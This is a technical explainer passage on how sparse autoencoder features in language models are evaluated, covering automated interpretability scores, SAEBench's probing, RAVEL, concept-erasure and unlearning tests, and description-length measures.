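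The average score across latents can miss problems with the SAE as a whole. Two latents that both detect French text can each score 1.0, because the judge scores them separately. Dead latents don't lower the average, because the sample leaves them out. The average also gives a latent that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that contributes to nearly every reconstruction.

Detection also doesn't test how a latent affects the model's output. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that predicting activations from text is entirely correlational. A latent could fire reliably on French text and have almost no effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues had already proposed intervention scoring to measure this effect. A researcher changes the model's activations along a latent's direction and checks whether a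 description predicts how the output changes. SAEBench's automated score doesn't include this test, and Wang and colleagues found only a weak association between that score and how well an SAE's latents can steer a model.

Paulo and Belrose also imagine a much stricter test, which would connect how understandable the latents are to how faithfully they reconstruct the model's activations. A person or a language model would predict the latents' values, and the researcher would decode these predictions in place of the encoder's output and run the rest of the model being studied on the result. If the predictions were accurate, that model should perform nearly as well as it does with the real values.

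Descriptions would have to be extremely accurate to replace the encoder, so this test would be very hard to pass. In an SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80, an average of 80 latents fire on each token. If the predictor wrongly marked each silent latent as firing on just one token in a thousand, it would add about 65 false activations per token. The ten random sequences in SAEBench's test may well contain no such error, so descriptions that score close to 1.0 could still be far too inaccurate to replace the encoder.

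### Testing the latents that fire most strongly

Zhang and Wang want SAEs to achieve the one-to-one match between latents and concepts described in the first section, which they call a basis of atomic interpretable units. A unit is atomic if we can assign responsibility to it in an explanation without breaking it down further. To check whether latents have a single meaning, they developed DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), which changes both the choice of latents and the question for the judge.

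DAME chooses latents by dominance, the share of the total activation on an input that comes from one latent:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

A latent's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input. If three latents fire with values 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and Wang average each latent's dominance over many inputs, use the averages to divide the latents into four equal groups, and sample from each group. They do this because a few latents account for a disproportionate share of the activation. The SAEs they studied had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, yet the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs.

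DAME shows the judge the description and three texts, one each from the low, medium and high parts of the latent's activation range, and asks it to put them in order. Only the exact order counts, so guessing scores about 17%. The judge always has something to distinguish, however rarely the latent fires. In a test with 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang compared each correct description with one that swapped the high and medium cases. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Predicting activation in bins, as Bills and colleagues did, scored it higher for 67. Yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22, as expected, since the latent fires in both cases.

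They then applied DAME to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. The judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of the SAEs. The gap depended on the design:

| Design | Accuracy for the most dominant quarter (%) | Difference from the rest (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
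| BatchTopK | 61.5 | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | −4.0 |
| P-annealing | 67.1 | −3.2 |
| ReLU | 60.5 | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8 | +1.7 |

The two positive differences were not statistically significant, and Zhang and Wang suggest that they may only reflect the high L0 of those SAEs.

The overall gap of 2.3 points is small but seems real. It persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, compared latents that fire equally often, and swapped the models that wrote and judged the descriptions. A latent with one meaning can still get a low ranking score, because its strength may depend on things that a short description leaves out. But Zhang and Wang also trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, where they needed no language model. There too, the firings of dominant latents were less likely to stay within a single concept.

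DAME evaluates latents one at a time, so Zhang and Wang checked for redundancy separately by counting pairs of latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many such near-duplicates as the average latent.

In one pair of latents from a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, one fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In Zhang and Wang's sample they fired 316 and 57 times, and only 7 of those firings coincided. But their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same word, "aim", more likely by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding. Both latents could have accurate descriptions and score highly on a detection test, but a reader of those descriptions would not learn that the two have nearly the same effect.

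### Scoring without a written description

A latent can get a low score because it is hard to understand or because the language model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose avoid this ambiguity by not using descriptions. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell texts that activate it from texts that don't. One way to test this is to show a judge several texts that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. The idea comes from a 2009 test of topic models, in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. The test works with human and language-model judges. But a judge may find the odd text by noticing that the others have something in common, without understanding what the latent responds to.

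Gao and colleagues still used descriptions, but replaced the language model with Neuron-to-Graph, a program that describes a latent by short text patterns. It starts from text on which the latent fires, trims it to the shortest piece that still makes it fire, and checks which of the remaining tokens can vary. For a latent that fires on "stop" in "please don't stop", it might drop "please" and produce the pattern "don't stop". Further examples might add "won't stop". Karvonen and colleagues note that the method measures both precision and recall on new text. The overly broad pattern "stop" would therefore get good recall but poor precision, whereas ten random sequences might not reveal the problem.

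Many ideas don't correspond to fixed strings of words. A latent for sarcasm would score badly on Neuron-to-Graph even if any reader could easily recognise it. The method also suits narrow latents, since a latent for one phrase is easier to capture than a latent for a topic. Gao and colleagues found that latents in wider SAEs were easier to describe with text patterns, and feature splitting could be part of the reason.

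Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, use neither descriptions nor a judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects, with each pair presenting the same subject in contrasting ways. For each pair, they average every latent's activation over the tokens of each story, which gives two vectors, $V_1$ and $V_2$. The score has three parts:

- The contrastive score $C$ is the largest entry of $|V_1 - V_2|$ after rescaling. It is high if some latent responds very differently to the two stories.
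- The independence score $I$ is the largest entry of $|(V_1 + V_2) - \text{average}|$ after rescaling, where the average is taken over all pairs. It is high if some latent responds unusually to this subject.
- The sparsity term $S$ grows with the number of active latents, and it lowers the score.

The final score is $C + I - 0.25\,S$. Gulko and colleagues compared it with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores for 48 SAEs. The same SAE scored higher on both measures in 77% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the rank correlation was 0.71.

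That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 to give the best match, apparently on the same 48 SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the rank correlation was 0.55. SAEBench's score tends to be higher for sparser SAEs, so a penalty on active latents will improve the match even if it is unrelated to how understandable the latents are. Each story pair also contributes only its most responsive latent to $C$ and to $I$, so an SAE could score well with a few good latents and thousands of unintelligible ones. CE-Bench takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it is better suited to a quick first comparison than to replacing a test of individual latents.

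### Do language models agree with people?

All tests that use a language model as judge assume that the judge's success is evidence about human understanding. Paulo and Belrose accept such judges only to the extent that their judgments correlate strongly with people's. Karvonen and colleagues rely on an earlier finding by Paulo and colleagues that model and human judgments did correlate in this kind of test.

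*From Input to Output* (2026) evaluates a system that describes both what activates a latent and what the latent does to the model's output. Two people independently rated 40 latents. The system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with one person's ratings and 0.78 with the other's. On whether a latent passed, the system agreed with the two people 95% and 92.5% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (92.5%).

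Forty latents is a small sample, though, so a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.8 would run from roughly 0.65 to 0.89. The pass figures correspond to 38 and 37 latents out of 40, and agreement is easy to reach if nearly everything passes. The two people agreed only 70% of the time on another task, labelling the relation between a latent's input and output sides.

Scores also depend on which model does the judging. On 250 Gemma Scope latents, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same pass decision 87.1% of the time for descriptions of the output and 80.4% for a broader score of the latent's function. SAEBench and DECODE use the same model to write descriptions and judge them, and *DECODE* acknowledges that the model may favour its own work. Yes-or-no questions with known answers leave less room for this bias than open-ended ratings.

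Researchers can more easily check whether a judge uses the description at all by swapping in the description of a different latent. Chen did this with 49 latents on text windows cut at random positions, using a commercial model called Jev to simulate the activations. The correlation between simulated and real activations was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For an open model with eight billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. Both models clearly used the descriptions, though their predictions were far from accurate.

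Human ratings also have weaknesses. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues describe existing crowdsourced evaluations as noisy and expensive in *Beyond Top Activations*, and note that they typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations. People and language models could agree well on those inputs and both be wrong about what the latent does on the rest.

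## How do benchmarks test whether features match known concepts?

In supervised tests, researchers start with a concept that people have already labelled, such as French text or the profession of nurse, and look for latents that match it. Automated interpretability works in the other direction, from a latent to a description that fits it. Supervised tests don't need a language model to judge descriptions, because researchers can check the latents against the labels. In detection tests, they check whether a few latents are enough to tell which texts contain the concept. In intervention tests, they change those latents and check whether the concept changes while other concepts stay the same.

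The first tests of this kind used models whose features researchers already knew. In 2024, Adam Karvonen, Benjamin Wright and others tested SAEs on models that play Othello and chess. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had traced this computation in detail, so Makelov and colleagues could build a set of correct directions to compare SAEs with. Researchers have traced few other behaviours this closely, so SAEBench relies on labelled text instead.

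### k-sparse probing

Unlike an ordinary probe, which can use every number in an activation, a *k*-sparse probe can use only *k* latents, so it does well only if a few latents carry the concept. Wes Gurnee and colleagues used the method on individual neurons in 2023, and Gao and colleagues later adapted it to SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Label to predict |
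| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias in Bios | Professional biographies | Profession |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | Product category or sentiment |
| Europarl | European Parliament proceedings | Language |
| GitHub | Source code | Programming language |
| AG News | News articles | Topic |

Each task compares one class with the others, for example nurses with several other professions. The procedure is:

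1. Take 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and cut each to 128 tokens. For source code, skip the first 150 characters, which often contain a licence notice.
2. Run each text through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation value over the tokens.
3. For each latent, find the difference between its average on the positive training texts and its average on the negative ones. Keep the *k* latents with the largest difference.
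4. Train a logistic regression classifier on those *k* latents.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test texts, and average over tasks.

SAEBench reports results for *k* = 1, 2 and 5, and Karvonen and colleagues focus on *k* = 1 because a concept is easiest to work with if it has its own latent. With one latent, the probe predicts "nurse" if the latent's average value is above a threshold. Larger values of *k* allow for concepts spread over several latents, for instance because of feature splitting.

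On the Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, Chanin obtained average accuracies of 0.72, 0.77 and 0.85 for the three values of *k*. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer with a probe on a few raw entries of the activation. SAE latents match these concepts better than individual neurons do, though a single latent still misclassifies many examples.

Some of those mistakes may come from step 3. Suppose one latent averages 20.5 on French texts and 19.5 on the rest, but varies a lot within both groups, while another averages 0.8 on French texts and 0 on the rest. The second is the better detector, but the probe uses the first because its two averages are further apart. This may be rare, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the simple rule did about as well as more complicated ones.

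The test is lenient in other ways. A latent for French can fail on some French words, as happens in absorption, and still have a high average over a whole French text, so SAEBench's separate absorption score is needed to find such gaps. The negatives also come from the same dataset as the positives. A latent that fires on anything to do with hospitals could easily tell nurses from accountants and architects, and so be counted as a match for "nurse". A high score shows that some latent separates the classes in this dataset, but not that the latent represents the labeled concept.

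### The sae-probes version

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 binary datasets to test whether SAEs help people build better probes. Ordinary probes usually did better, as a later section discusses. *SAE Bench* uses the same datasets to evaluate SAEs in its second version of sparse probing, called sae-probes. This takes about five minutes per SAE after 25 minutes of setup.

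The new tasks are more varied, and many are harder. In different tasks, the probe has to tell whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, whether the answer to a science question is correct, whether a tweet is happy, or whether an athlete plays basketball. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the project, says the researchers wanted to avoid "street-lighting effects". The phrase comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street light because he can see better there.

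The procedure differs from the original in three main ways. First, Kantamneni and colleagues take the latents' values at the last token instead of averaging them over the text. The model has processed the whole text by then, but these values can reflect earlier information only if the model carried it forward to the last token. Texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, so the distance can be long.

Second, they rank latents by the absolute difference in means. If $\bar z_i^{+}$ and $\bar z_i^{-}$ are the averages of latent $i$ on the positive and negative training texts, they keep the $k$ latents with the largest

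$$\left|\,\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}\,\right|$$

A latent that goes quiet when the concept is present can therefore be selected too.

Third, an L1 penalty on the probe's weights pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to zero. The researcher chooses the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means training the probe at several strengths, checking each on data held out from training, and keeping the best. The test texts are not used in this choice. Kantamneni and colleagues scored their probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive text above a random negative one. SAEBench also reports accuracy.

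The Python package *SAE Probes Benchmark* can run the test on any compatible SAE. Its example uses *k* = 1 and *k* = 16. For benchmarking, its documentation recommends the "normal" setting over the settings with scarce or unbalanced training data. The package saves a separate result for each dataset, which is useful because an average doesn't show which concepts an SAE misses.

The choice of tasks can change how SAEs compare. On the original tasks, Chanin measured a one-latent accuracy of 0.756 for the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.722 for the one with 65,000. On sae-probes, both scored 0.763. A researcher who used only the original tasks might have concluded that the narrower SAE had cleaner latents.

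Both versions use only the encoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired exactly as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. This made the reconstructions useless but barely changed accuracy, which went from 0.858 to 0.857 on a reduced set of the original tasks with *k* = 5. Chanin also tried an SAE with random weights and the same L0, which scored 0.744, so a score of 0.75 in this setup would be little evidence that an SAE had learned anything.

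### RAVEL: moving Paris to Japan

To test the decoder as well, researchers have to change the latents and see what happens. Jing Huang and colleagues introduced RAVEL ("Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models") in 2024 to compare methods for separating a model's knowledge of different attributes, and Karvonen and colleagues adapted it for SAEBench.

The SAEBench version covers two kinds of entity. Cities have a country, a continent and a language, and Nobel laureates have a country of birth, a field and a gender. Karvonen and colleagues have the model complete all the prompts in the dataset, then keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which it is most accurate. Without this step, an edit might fail only because the model didn't know the fact.

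Suppose we want to change the country of Paris and leave its language alone. We run the model on a prompt about Paris and a prompt about Tokyo, and encode the activation at each city's name (the last token, if the name has several). Then we copy some of Tokyo's latent values into Paris:

$$f_{\text{new}} = (1-m)\odot f(\text{Paris}) + m\odot f(\text{Tokyo})$$

Here $m$ is a mask with a 1 for each latent to copy and a 0 for each one to leave alone, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. We decode $f_{\text{new}}$, replace the original activation with the result, and run the rest of the model. The output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

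The mask is learned from examples. Gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice directly, so each latent starts with a value between 0 and 1, and training gradually pushes these values towards one end or the other. Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 examples. In half of them the attribute should change, and in the other half a different attribute should stay the same. They use another 3,000 examples to calculate two scores:

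- The cause score measures how often the targeted attribute changes to the new value.
- The isolation score measures how often the other attributes keep their old values.

The disentanglement score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. For the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, Chanin obtained a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736, which average to 0.706.

Copying no latents would give a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, provided that the SAE reconstructs activations well. Copying every latent would give roughly the reverse, so an SAE could score about 0.5 without separating any attributes. As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues report a score of 0.87 for a method that learns its own directions from the labelled examples instead of using an SAE's latents. The Gemma Scope SAE's score is a little over halfway from 0.5 to 0.87.

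Scores can also fall well below 0.5. Chanin's SAE with the shuffled decoder scored 0.29, presumably because its reconstructions destroyed the model's information about the cities. Reconstruction errors affect RAVEL scores because the benchmark replaces the whole original activation with the decoded one. Some other interventions add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, but Karvonen and colleagues found that doing this in RAVEL often lowered the score by about 0.02. An SAE with better reconstruction may therefore score higher on RAVEL even if its latents are no better separated.

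A high RAVEL score means that changing some set of the SAE's latents can change the country the model predicts for a city without changing the language it predicts. The set may be large, because the score doesn't penalize the number of latents in the mask. Someone trying to find the country latents by reading descriptions might therefore have to read many of them.

Some edits can also lower the isolation score of an SAE that represents the model correctly. For example, changing the country of Paris to Japan is supposed to leave its continent as Europe. This is possible if the model stores the two facts separately. But if the model computes the continent from the country, successfully changing the country will also move Paris to Asia, and the isolation score will fall.

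### Removing a spurious correlation

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests that set a fixed number of chosen latents to zero. Changing one strong latent may alter a model's answer even if many other latents also carry the concept. But zeroing latents removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it.

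Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is based on an earlier method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the latents that a classifier relies on and removes those that look irrelevant to its task. SCR replaces the person with an automatic rule:

1. Choose two professions from Bias in Bios, such as professor and nurse.
2. Make a biased training set that contains only male professors and female nurses. Train a linear classifier on it.
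3. Make a balanced set that contains all four combinations of gender and profession. Measure how well the classifier predicts profession on this set.
4. Train a second linear probe to predict gender, and use it to find the latents most responsible for gender.
5. Set those latents to zero, and measure the classifier's accuracy on the balanced set again.

In the biased set, gender and profession always go together, so the classifier can use either. Suppose it is always right when the two agree, which they do in half of the balanced set. In the other half, it must follow one or the other. If it follows profession in a fraction $p$ of these cases, its accuracy is $0.5 + 0.5p$ for profession and $1 - 0.5p$ for gender. These always average 0.75. A classifier that predicts gender well must therefore predict profession badly, and removing the gender information can improve its accuracy on profession.

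To choose latents in step 4, Karvonen and colleagues give each latent an attribution score:

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot P)\,(\bar f_i^{+} - \bar f_i^{-})$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $P$ is the gender probe's weight vector, and the last two terms are the latent's average values on texts about women and texts about men. The first factor is how much the probe's output changes when the latent's value goes up by 1. The second is how much more the latent fires on one gender than the other. A latent with factors of 0.5 and 2 gets a score of 1. A latent that strongly affects the probe but fires equally on both gets 0. The test removes the latents with the largest absolute scores. SAEBench tries between 5 and 500 latents and uses 20 for its main results, since a person could reasonably inspect that many.

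After zeroing the latents, Karvonen and colleagues add the SAE's original reconstruction error back. If $L$ is the set of removed latents, the classifier receives

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

which is the original activation minus the contributions of those latents. Everything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. Fidelity therefore has no direct effect on the score, unlike in RAVEL.

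The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the removal, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the wanted concept. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the oracle reaches 0.95, the score is $0.15/0.35$, or about 0.43. If the gender latents also encoded profession, removing them could lower the accuracy and make the score negative.

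In the best result for professors and nurses on Pythia-70M, a very small model, accuracy on profession rose from 0.72 to 0.91, while accuracy on gender fell from 0.77 to 0.52, which is almost chance. The SAE had gender latents that could be removed with little loss of information about profession.

On Gemma-2-2B, the same setup produced a classifier that relied mainly on profession, with an accuracy of 0.86 on profession and 0.64 on gender. Removing gender could not help much, so Karvonen and colleagues instead removed the profession latents, which raised accuracy on gender to 0.83. This still fairly tests whether the SAE separates the two concepts, but it no longer resembles removing an unwanted bias.

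The score also depends on how the classifier was trained. With a large batch size, the Gemma classifier learned so little about gender that its accuracy was below 0.55, and a smaller batch gave a more even mixture. The mixture matters because it changes the score's denominator, which is the gap between the oracle's accuracy and the classifier's starting accuracy. If the oracle reaches 0.95, a gain of one percentage point adds about 0.03 to the score when the classifier starts at 0.60, and about 0.11 when it starts at 0.86.

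SAEBench averages the score over four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories. In the Amazon reviews, sentiment replaces gender, so the biased classifier might learn to recognise book reviews partly by whether the reviewer liked the product.

An SAE can get a high SCR score even if the removed latents aren't understandable. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to filter the selected latents by how they related to the concepts, based on each latent's top examples. After adjusting the prompt, they measured Claude's agreement with their own ratings using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. SCR scores with and without the filter had a correlation of 0.81, which suggests that the selected latents are often understandable. SAEBench leaves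 the filter out to save money and avoid the LLM judge's biases.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that can be made to coincide, and few datasets have them. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only one label with several classes. For these classes, SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories.

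The researcher trains a separate probe for each class, then finds the latents that contribute most to each probe. The attribution score is the same as in SCR, but its sign matters because the test should remove only latents that count in favour of the class. The researcher then zeroes the latents for one class, measures how much each probe's accuracy drops, and repeats this for every class.

Suppose there are three professions, and the probes lose the following numbers of percentage points:

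| Latents removed | Dentist probe | Attorney probe | Filmmaker probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dentist | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Attorney | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| Filmmaker | 2 | 1 | 27 |

The diagonal shows the damage to the intended probes, which averages 27 points. The other six entries average 2 points. The TPP score is the difference, 25 points or 0.25. In symbols, let $A_j$ be the accuracy of probe $j$ at the start and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after removing the latents for class $i$. Then

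$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The SAEBench paper prints the subtractions inside the brackets in the opposite order, as $A_{i,j} - A_j$. That formula would give −0.25 in this example, and the best-separated SAEs would have the most negative scores. The printed sign is almost certainly reversed, because the paper's text treats higher scores as better, and Chanin also describes TPP as the damage to the target probe minus the damage to the others.

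For a high score, the selected latents must carry most of what the intended probe uses and little of what the other probes use. A low score doesn't show which condition failed. If removing any set of latents lowered every probe's accuracy by 27 points, the score would be 0. If it lowered only the intended probe's accuracy, by 2 points, the score would be 0.02.

The second kind of failure seems to be common when the test removes few latents. For the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, Chanin's TPP score was 0.045 with 20 latents removed and 0.345 with 500. So 20 latents contained only a small part of what distinguished each class, even though a probe can classify many texts correctly using only five. These results are compatible because a few latents may be enough to recognise a dentist's biography, but a probe can still use many other clues once those latents are removed, such as words about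 teeth, clinics and patients.

Karvonen and colleagues also noticed in 2024 that an untrained SAE could do fairly well on TPP without the language-model filter, even though nobody would consider its latents interpretable. About 9,000 of them fired on each token, compared with 2,304 dimensions in the activation. TPP scores are therefore most useful for comparing SAEs with similar L0s. Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP at all, for reasons covered in a later section.

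### Unlearning

In the unlearning test, Karvonen and colleagues try to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without affecting its other abilities. They find latents that fire often on biology texts from the WMDP dataset and rarely on Wikipedia articles, take the top 10 or 20, and set each to a large negative value whenever it fires. Then they test the model on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and about unrelated subjects such as US history and geography, using only questions that it originally answered correctly regardless of the order of the options. They try several settings for each SAE, discard those that reduce accuracy on the unrelated subjects below 99%, and base the score on the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. A high score means that changing a few latents can lower biology accuracy with little effect on the other subjects tested. It doesn't show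 that the knowledge is gone, since the method changes latents while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The score also covers only one topic, because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning question sets to make the test meaningful.

### Concepts without labels, and labels without concepts

All these tests cover only concepts for which someone has labelled data. In the original version of sparse probing, 35 tasks with five latents each can involve at most 175 latents, which is less than 0.3% of an SAE with 65,000. The other latents could be excellent or meaningless without changing the score. Adding datasets helps, but even 113 tasks involve fewer than 600 latents at *k* = 5. Supervised tests also can't measure whether an SAE reveals concepts nobody thought to label, which is when SAEs are most interesting.

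The available labels also tend to be broad. An SAE that splits the concept of a nurse into several narrower latents would score worse on one-latent probing than an SAE with a single nurse latent, even if the model represents those narrower distinctions.

A label may not correspond to anything the model represents as a unit. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that their tests rely on human concepts that may not match the model's representations. For example, whether a headline appeared on the front page depends on an editor's decision and on what else happened that day. A model might predict it from separate features for famous people, wars and elections. An SAE that recovered all of these features perfectly would still have no front-page latent, so its one-latent score would be low.

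In his experiments with synthetic data, Chanin allowed for labels that describe several features by testing SAEs on combinations of known features as well as single ones. For instance, a concept could be present when either of two features was present, just as "starts with L" covers both capital and lowercase letters. With a real model, a researcher who sees a low score can't easily tell whether the SAE missed a feature or the label describes several.

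High scores can be misleading too. Karvonen and colleagues trained ordinary probes on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The random model had learned nothing about professions, languages or news, so its probes must have predicted many of the labels from which words appeared in the text. A latent that responds to "patients" and "ward" might therefore score well as a detector of nurses without representing the profession.

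## What does description length measure, and what kind of feature does it favour?

The description length of some data is the number of bits needed to send it under an agreed code. A code can be short only if it exploits regularities in the data, so description length measures how much structure a model has found. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a version of Occam's razor that favours the model with the shortest total description among those that do a task equally well.

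Researchers use the name minimum description length (MDL) for two measures that could apply to SAEs. One is the length of the SAE's code, which is the number of bits needed to send an activation by listing its active latents. Computing it requires no labels or language model. The other is MDL probing, which counts the bits needed to send a concept's labels to someone who already has the activations or the latents. An SAE could have a short code and still do badly on MDL probing, for example if none of its latents relate to the labelled concept.

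### Sending an activation as a list of latents

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine using an SAE to send a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder, then the latents' values for each token, which the friend decodes into an approximation of the activation. The total length of this two-part code is the length of the decoder plus the length of all the latent values. Because the decoder is sent only once, Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore its length when there are many tokens.

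Most latents are zero on any one token, so the sender only has to say which ones are active and how strongly. This gives an upper bound on the bits per token:

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here $D$ is the width, $B$ is the number of bits for each active value, and $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to identify one of the $D$ latents. At a fixed fidelity, an SAE usually needs more latents in total to use fewer active ones. A plot of fidelity against L0 doesn't penalise the extra latents, but under the bound they increase the number of bits needed to identify each active latent.

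Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, whose activations have 768 numbers. They compare an existing SAE with two extremes, using 7 bits per value:

| What the sender transmits | Calculation | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latents of an SAE with L0 = 65 and 25,000 latents | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| The activation itself | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent for each possible input | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

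The last figure differs from the published one, which is 13,993. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the SAE's training sequences have 128 tokens, so there are $50{,}257^{128}$ possible inputs and it takes 1,999 bits to specify one. The bound adds 7 bits for the latent's value, but 13,993 is 1,999 multiplied by 7, which looks like a mistake. The only version of the *Interpretability as Compression* preprint, from October 2024, has the higher figure.

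The ordinary SAE has the shortest code with or without the correction, but with it, one latent per input takes fewer bits than the raw activation instead of more. The comparison also favours the SAE, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are meant to lose nothing.

Counting the bits needed to name a latent also does little to rule out memorisation on a finite dataset. The memorising SAE from earlier had 500 million latents, one for each training token. Naming one of them takes only 29 bits, so the bound is 36 bits per token, far less than 1,405. Most of this SAE's description length comes from its decoder, which for GPT-2 would have to store 768 numbers for every token. At 7 bits each, that is 5,376 bits per token, the same as sending the activations directly. For the SAE with 25,000 latents, the decoder adds about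 0.3 bits per token when spread over 500 million tokens. So it is safe to ignore the decoder only when there are far fewer latents than tokens. Checking the error on new text would also expose the memorising SAE, since it would reconstruct that text badly.

Among the SAEs that researchers normally train, the bound depends mostly on L0. In SAEBench's collection, each active latent takes about 19 bits at the smallest width and 23 at the largest (again with 7 bits per value), while L0 varies by a factor of 32. Description length therefore penalises extra width only weakly. Going from 16,000 latents to 65,000 raises the bits per active latent from 21 to 23, so the wider SAE has the shorter code if it reaches the same fidelity with about 9% fewer active latents.

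### Latents that make sense one at a time

A compressed file is short, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity. If $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ are the parts of the code that come from each latent, and $e$ is the explanation of a code, then

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Someone who understands each active latent separately should also understand them all together. When the explanations are in words, adding them means something like putting the words side by side, so "French", "formal" and "letter" add up to "a formal French letter".

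They argue that people can only understand an SAE one latent at a time. With 25,000 latents there are over 300 million pairs, so nobody could learn how each pair interacts. A decoder with more layers might allow a shorter code, but the effect of one latent could then depend on which others were active. An ordinary SAE avoids this because its decoder adds up one direction per active latent.

But this guarantees only that the vectors are additive, and the explanations may not be. In the earlier example of absorption, the decoder was linear, but a reader still had to know about the "short" latent to understand why the "starts with S" latent did not activate on that word.

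Independent additivity also affects how to count the bits. The sender encodes each latent separately, so the total length is the sum of the lengths for each latent. If the sender and receiver know how often each latent fires, they can do better than the bound above. A latent that is simply on or off and fires with probability $p$ costs, on average, its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

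Entropy can distinguish between codes with the same L0. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens takes 0.72 bits per token to encode, while two latents that each fire on 10% together take 0.94, though both options contribute 0.2 to L0. The blog post *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* argues that such ties are a real problem. It describes a Gemma Scope SAE that allows two different explanations of the same activations with equal L0 and equal error, and it proposes using description length to choose between them.

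### When splitting a feature saves bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small model of feature splitting to show how description length and sparsity can favour different SAEs. Suppose features A and B can each be present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each feature, and both fire when both features are present. Or it can have three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". Both SAEs give the same reconstruction.

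The version with three latents always has the lower L0, since only one latent fires when both features are present. Whether it has the shorter code depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present on 10% of tokens, the costs are:

| How often A and B co-occur | L0 with two latents | L0 with three | Bits with two latents | Bits with three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
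| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

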